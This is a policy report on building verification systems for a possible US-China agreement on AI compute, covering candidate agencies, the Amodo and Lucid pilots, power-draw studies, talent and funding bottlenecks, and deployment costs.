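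Secrecy would be another problem, because NNSA's staff are used to classified work and both sides would have to examine a treaty device. The work would probably need a separate, unclassified programme at one of the laboratories. China might still distrust that programme, since NNSA makes nuclear weapons and helps to enforce chip controls.

### Other candidates

CAISI has better contacts with AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it test advanced models. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis considers it the government's largest source of expertise in such testing. However, the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model.

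CAISI's position in the government is also unstable. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because Burns had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. A verification programme needs to keep its staff and test sites for years, and AI companies might hesitate to reveal their hardware designs to a body whose leadership and duties change so quickly.

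DARPA could probably start sooner than most agencies, because it already knows how to run risky technical projects and is working with AI companies on AI Forge. Its plan in the 1970s to end Vela suggests that it would be less suited to maintaining finished equipment. DARPA could pay for several competing prototypes and pass the best one to another agency, but only if Congress had already chosen that agency.

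A consortium like the one IFP proposes could set requirements and provide test sites, roles that are now unfilled. But it would depend on its members' continued support, and it could not promise a foreign government access to an American data centre.

An international body would be the most natural final user of the equipment, because governments might trust its inspectors more than a rival's, as they do with the IAEA. But it could not run the research until governments had agreed to create and fund it, which is too late for work that takes years. Governments might also propose competing locations for it. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and the United States would probably be as reluctant to accept equipment from there as China would be to accept it from CAISI.

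NNSA seems the best choice to run an American research programme, with CAISI handling most of the contact with companies. NNSA is the only candidate that has maintained verification specialists and test sites for long periods without a treaty. The case for a consortium would be stronger if Congress were unwilling to pay, or if Chinese engineers could join from the beginning. Whichever body ran the research, both governments would still have to agree on who would carry out inspections.

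### No clear lead in Washington or Beijing

Choosing an owner is difficult partly because neither government has decided who is in charge of risks from advanced AI. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which the people who know how to test AI models often lack authority, and the agencies with authority often lack that knowledge.

In Washington, CAISI tests models and NNSA tests them for nuclear risks, while the National Security Agency has much more influence over classified work. The State Department has an arms control bureau, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has only a small staff for the job, is expected to play an important part in the dialogue with China because the dialogue grew out of trade talks. Under the June executive order, the government asks companies to let it test their most capable models for up to 30 days before release.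 Participation is voluntary, the tests focus on hacking, and several agencies want to lead.

Responsibility in Beijing is just as divided. The internet regulator handles online content and data security, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the state planning agency oversees investment in data centres. The foreign ministry represents China in talks on AI, but it has little technical expertise and cannot give orders to the others. China's closest counterpart to CAISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutions rather than a government agency. The network does not test models itself, although several members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make joint work awkward.

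The Asia Society Center for China Analysis focuses mainly on testing models, but verification would involve even more agencies than testing does. Inspectors would need access to chips and buildings, so the Chinese side would have to include the bodies that plan data centres and set hardware standards, as well as AI safety researchers. The American side would need a way to get companies to cooperate. If only diplomats and model testers attended the talks, they might agree to a joint experiment without being able to arrange it.

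Some evidence suggests that this matters. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the American administration changed. The Asia Society Center for China Analysis says this was mainly because diplomats and White House security staff ran them, without institutions that had technical expertise and authority over advanced models. The new administration might have ended the talks anyway. Still, the weapons specialists who met in Geneva in 1987 could themselves carry out the experiment they had proposed.

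## What pilots and researchers say is slowing the work

Nobody in government has taken charge of AI verification, but several teams are already building prototypes. Their experience suggests that the main obstacle changes as a tool develops. For an early prototype, it is usually a shortage of engineers with the right skills. Testing a complete system by attacking it takes expensive hardware and a lot of time, and installing one widely would depend on decisions that only companies and governments can make. The evidence is limited, partly because the two main pilots have published little about their staff, budgets or delays.

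### Amodo's pilot

Amodo Design is testing recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for judging whether a rerun matches the original output despite small, unavoidable rounding differences. Engineers can compare each rerun with what the taps recorded.

Amodo does not seem to have published the pilot's team size, cost, schedule or results. Filling a rack could easily have used up the $1.2 million it received in the flexHEG round, so the firm probably has other funding or borrowed hardware.

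Amodo has made more progress on its supporting projects. It runs a "Side Channel Cloud" of chips fitted with sensors for security research, which Kimpson cites in the paper on detecting training from a chip's power supply. Amodo has also tested wiping a rack's memory. A verifier might want the operator to do this periodically and prove it, so that a secret training run would lose its progress. Amodo's first test took about 24 hours and apparently left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. No operator would accept losing a day's business at every wipe, but engineers can probably shorten the process without help from a chipmaker or a government.

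### Lucid's test bed

Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* gives a much fuller plan. Lucid is installing its equipment on two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute, which runs ordinary computing jobs on them. At $30,000 each, the 16 chips would cost about $480,000. The project is due to last 18 months.

Lucid wants to verify claims about where the chips are, what kind of work they do, and which model they are running. A small circuit board starts up before the rest of the server, checks its firmware and signs its power readings. A programmable network card limits and measures traffic without storing the contents. Another device inside the cluster compares all these signals with a signed list of declared jobs and issues a receipt. The receipts form a chain, so altering an old one would break its links to later ones. To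 cheat, an operator would have to fake several kinds of evidence and make them agree.

Lucid does not review the red team's test plan in advance. The attackers will try to replace firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, smuggle data through the network and tamper with the equipment by hand. Lucid aims to detect chips that have moved and traffic above the agreed limit, and to fix every serious flaw the tests expose.

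Another target is to estimate computing from power use to within 10%. An error of that size could hide less than two chips' worth of work on 16 chips, but 10,000 chips' worth in a data centre with 100,000.

Lucid was only starting the project when it published this plan, so it had no results or delays to report. It gives no budget or team size. Lucid says that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It thinks the hardest parts are the number of devices that the network traffic would have to pass through and making sure that each one is installed correctly.

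Lucid also reports the grades from Amodo's status review of the field. The algorithms for recomputation have made good progress, but the work of turning them into a usable system has not. Amodo considers the security of the recomputation servers, result reporting, checks on tap installation, and physical security and audits to be off track. Nobody has started red teaming recomputation. This pattern makes sense because a researcher can improve an algorithm alone with a rented chip, whereas testing physical security takes a building, guards and people trying to get past them.

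### Other experiments

Recent experiments have shown that some verification methods are weaker than researchers hoped. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much secret computing an operator could hide from a power meter. On Nvidia A100 chips, in the worst case, the meter readings alone could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity.

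Power readings can miss hidden work because the same amount of electricity can power very different amounts of computing. When the researchers designed hidden work to use the same energy as the declared work, they could hide at least 41% of capacity. If the verifier could rerun the declared work under the observed conditions, that share fell to as little as 5.9%, which would still leave room for 5,900 chips' worth of hidden work in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Kimpson's detector for a single H200 was much better at spotting training, but training would be harder to detect if an operator disguised its power use.

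These results matter for funding because a better meter alone would not solve the problem. The verifier would also need recomputation, which requires trusted machines and some way to run the operator's code on them.

Recomputation has advanced. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions a prototype by Roy Rinberg of Harvard that handles outputs that do not repeat exactly. Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers are still slow, but Daniel Kang's group at Illinois and others have made them much faster over the past two years. Current versions of confidential computing are generally unsuitable for the largest models, which take up several terabytes of memory. Outside researchers can keep working on recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs, but for confidential computing they depend more on what chipmakers build.

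### What researchers say

Baker and colleagues based their RAND working paper on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They think every technical problem they identified has plausible solutions, but that a determined state could get around the chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. They list 14 tasks in hardware, computer science and organisational work. The tasks include designing network taps, predicting how much power a given workload should use, and building small computing clusters that both sides can guard. The last three are research funding, pilot programmes and red teaming. The list does not show which of these is scarcest.

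Harack and colleagues estimated that states could verify rules on data centres after a few years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty might cover secret military and intelligence work. One scheme they consider feasible needs special-purpose devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked. But their estimate depends on serious effort, and nobody is making an effort on that scale.

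Scher and Thiergart put more emphasis on time. They wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, and that some needed "substantial serial time", meaning time for steps that must be done in sequence. Their list of projects to start early includes tracking chips through the supply chain and developing chips that can run finished models but not train new ones. They were more optimistic about one version of the flexHEG, which they thought engineers could probably design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips.

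About 40 people from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits spent several days on the same questions at a workshop in Berkeley. The Future of Life Institute, one of the flexHEG donors, initiated it. The participants mostly agreed on a first system to build, in which the operator declares its work and the verifier checks it with devices added to the data centre and a secure cluster. One participant wrote afterwards that the field was short of talent, funding and the capacity to coordinate. Participants also found that hardly anyone in mainland China was working on verification for a treaty.

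Naci Cankaya, the engineer behind several of the network tap designs, gives a slightly different explanation in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya says a shortage of people and the lack of a shared vision are slowing the work, and argues that clear goals would make it easier to hire and raise money. The paper proposes a complete design and invites specialists to point out its mistakes.

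Most of the people and groups reporting these problems need funding. Cankaya and Scher work or have worked at a nonprofit that relies on donations, Amodo and Lucid sell their engineering skills, and the Berkeley account ends with an appeal for funders and recruits. They have less to gain from admitting that they lack skilled staff or a clear goal than from saying they lack money, so their complaints about staff and goals deserve more weight.

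### Money

No funder seems to have published which AI verification proposals it refused, so the evidence on whether a lack of money is slowing the work is indirect. In mid-2026, funders seemed to be looking for applicants. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, the organisers offered quick research grants, and Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organisations in the field. IFP offered $10,000 for a winning proposal and help finding funding and a team. Funders would have less reason to make these offers if they already had many strong applicants, although they might still hope to find better ones.

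These offers mostly suited individuals and small projects. Some useful work is cheap enough for this kind of funding, such as building a demonstration version of the tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed.

Larger tests need advanced hardware, and IFP calls access to it "a major bottleneck". Its ideal cluster for prototypes would cost several times the total of all published core grants. A donor or government could buy the chips if companies did not lend them, so the problem is partly a lack of money, although IFP describes it as one of access.

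The flexHEG grants are a partial test of how much funding can achieve. The donors announced $4.1 million at about the time that Scher and Thiergart made their estimate of less than two years. Two years have now passed, and nobody seems to have announced a finished flexHEG that outsiders have tested, so the grants evidently were not enough to produce the device on schedule. The teams may have unpublished results, and $4.1 million divided among nine recipients may have been too little.

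### Talent

The signs of a talent shortage are stronger. At the time of the May workshop, Amodo, Lucid and RAND were all hiring researchers and engineers to build prototypes. If the field has barely 50 people, as IFP reports, the three could easily end up taking staff from one another. None of them has said how long its posts stayed empty, so this evidence doesn't prove there is a shortage.

The Berkeley account says the field needs specialists, including engineers who program reconfigurable chips, experts on data centre networks and optical components, cryptographers, and people who build hardware for high-frequency trading. These people can earn a great deal elsewhere. Higher salaries and longer grants would bring some of them in, so the talent shortage is partly due to a lack of money.

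More than 100 people attended the May workshop, held alongside a leading computer security conference. This is at least twice IFP's estimate of the field's size. Many attendees probably work on related problems, such as protecting data in the cloud, and could move to verification faster than a new graduate could learn the subject. The pool of possible recruits is therefore considerably larger than the field.

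AI research agents can already do some of this work. IFP describes an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time achieved 23%. Many verification tasks suit such agents because a computer can score the results. These tasks include speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, training a detector on power readings, and proving that a device's software follows its specification.

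Agents can also help with red teaming. Anthropic said its Mythos model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A small red team with such a model could search a verification device's software far more thoroughly than it could alone. But a state that wanted to cheat could use such a model too, so the devices would have to withstand better attacks.

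As AI agents take over more of the programming and mathematics, the shortage of people will probably be worst in hardware and physical security, because agents can't clamp a probe to a power cable, watch a technician install a tap or persuade a data centre's owner to allow either. These are also the areas that Amodo graded as off track.

### Industry access

Engineers have done a lot in both pilots without an AI company's help. Amodo has its own rack, and Lucid found a research institute willing to put experimental devices on working servers. Only one of the 14 tasks on the RAND list, getting better security features adopted in leading chips, plainly needs a chipmaker's agreement. Researchers can at least start the other technical tasks on hardware they buy, rent or design themselves.

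Cankaya's proposed system uses parts already on the market and does not rely on any security feature in the AI chips, but it needs much more access to the building. The verifier would monitor who enters, inspect the cabling, and install sensors to detect hidden radio or sound signals. A team could rehearse this at a research institute, but operators of a large commercial data centre might find it much harder to accept.

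Some tasks would be difficult to finish on purchased hardware. One is rerunning a leading AI company's actual software. Researchers usually work with public models, and a company's private code may produce mismatches that public models do not. Another is tapping the links inside a very large cluster, where traffic is much heavier than at the edge of the building.

The third is to learn how often an honest operator would set off an alarm. A stray particle from space can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and the checking software can also produce errors. Cankaya expects a full system to check millions of pieces of work a day. If it checked five million and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise five false alarms a day. A test on 16 chips might run for months without one, so engineers would have no chance to learn what causes them. The two governments would need that information to agree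 on how to respond to an alarm.

Lack of access is therefore not holding up most of today's prototypes. It will probably become a serious obstacle within a year or two if the pilots go well, because they would then move to a much larger cluster.

### Steps that must come in order

More money and staff can speed up only the work that teams can share. Suppose a hypothetical five-year programme has 18 months of steps that must be done in order and 42 months of work that teams could divide equally. With *n* teams, the programme would take 18 + 42/*n* months. Two teams would finish in 39 months and six in 25, but adding teams could never bring the total below 18 months.

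Several steps in verification work have to happen in order. A red team cannot attack a complete system until someone has built and installed it. Engineers then have to fix the flaws before the red team tries again. New AI chips take years to design and manufacture, so a security feature that misses one generation has to wait for another. Under a treaty, each government would also want time to examine the finished device, as in the Trilateral Initiative.

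Some waiting is avoidable. The red team can look for weaknesses in a design before anyone builds it. IFP recommends this partly because an attack on a working system may miss some dangers, such as a blackmailed employee or a chip altered at the factory. Several teams can also build competing devices at the same time, so that one failure doesn't force the whole programme to start over.

The order in which the work must be done is unlikely to be the main problem today, because much of the work that could start now has nobody doing it. Order would matter more in a crisis. If governments offered a billion dollars for a working system, they could hire many more engineers, but they would still have to wait for the system to be attacked and repaired.

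### No customer

Lucid, like Amodo, has asked companies and governments which claims matter most, and it calls its own three claims a best guess. Amodo says some tools are useful for many rules and others for only one, so a team could spend years on a device that no treaty needs.

Different rules can require completely different engineering. Suppose two governments agreed that certain data centres could run finished models but not train new ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in small groups, perhaps 128 in each, with fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything else. Text answers are small enough to pass through the slow links, but training a model across many groups normally means exchanging huge updates. For a model with a trillion parameters, an update at one byte per parameter is about a terabyte, which would take about 28 hours to send at 10 megabytes a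 second. A cheater could compress the updates or send them less often, but training would probably still be much slower. Scher and Thiergart think this approach needs only minor changes to existing technology.

Slow links would not help enforce a rule against using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a secret propaganda campaign, because the verifier would need to know the model's inputs and outputs. Cankaya doesn't know which rule governments will choose, so the proposed system records enough evidence to identify every run of a model. This would cover almost any rule, but the system would be bigger than a narrow treaty needs.

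Companies can sometimes replace governments as the customer. Participants at the May workshop focused particularly on proving which version of a model is running, because businesses as well as arms controllers want this. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would link a model's answers to a specific set of weights. But no business has an obvious reason to prove to China that it isn't training a new model.

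Work on general tools can continue without a customer. Taps, secure enclosures and red-teaming methods will be useful under many rules, and Lucid expects most of its methods to outlast its first three claims. But without a customer, nobody can say how many false alarms are acceptable or when a device is good enough, and it is harder to convince skilled engineers that anyone will use the result.

### From a prototype to every data centre

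The obstacles to developing network taps change as the work advances. A small team can build a demonstration with a modest grant, so at that stage finding engineers is probably harder than paying them. The team then needs expensive hardware, a host for the installation and skilled attackers to test the system. Lucid has found a host and a red team for its system, but only for 16 chips.

*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that installing taps at the edge of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the cost of the site, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Taps on the links inside would be harder to install, and operators would probably have to introduce them in phases.

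A complete system would cost more. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A, a proposal for a verified agreement between the United States and China, estimates that the first round of equipment would cost a few billion dollars and that verification would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The first round would cost at least 200 times the published core grants, so donors could not pay for it. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on equipment and buildings in less than a week. Cankaya thinks operators and governments would probably accept a system that added less than 10% to the cost of the hardware, and preferably less than 1%.

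At this stage, the owners' permission to install the equipment would matter far more than money. Governments could order the companies to install it, but they are unlikely to do so until they have agreed on a rule for it to check.

Building verification into the chips themselves would take longer. A chipmaker would have to accept the design, build it into a future product and give both governments a way to check the result. Meanwhile, data centres would keep using millions of older chips. An agreement in the next few years would therefore probably have to rely on taps, sensors and inspectors.
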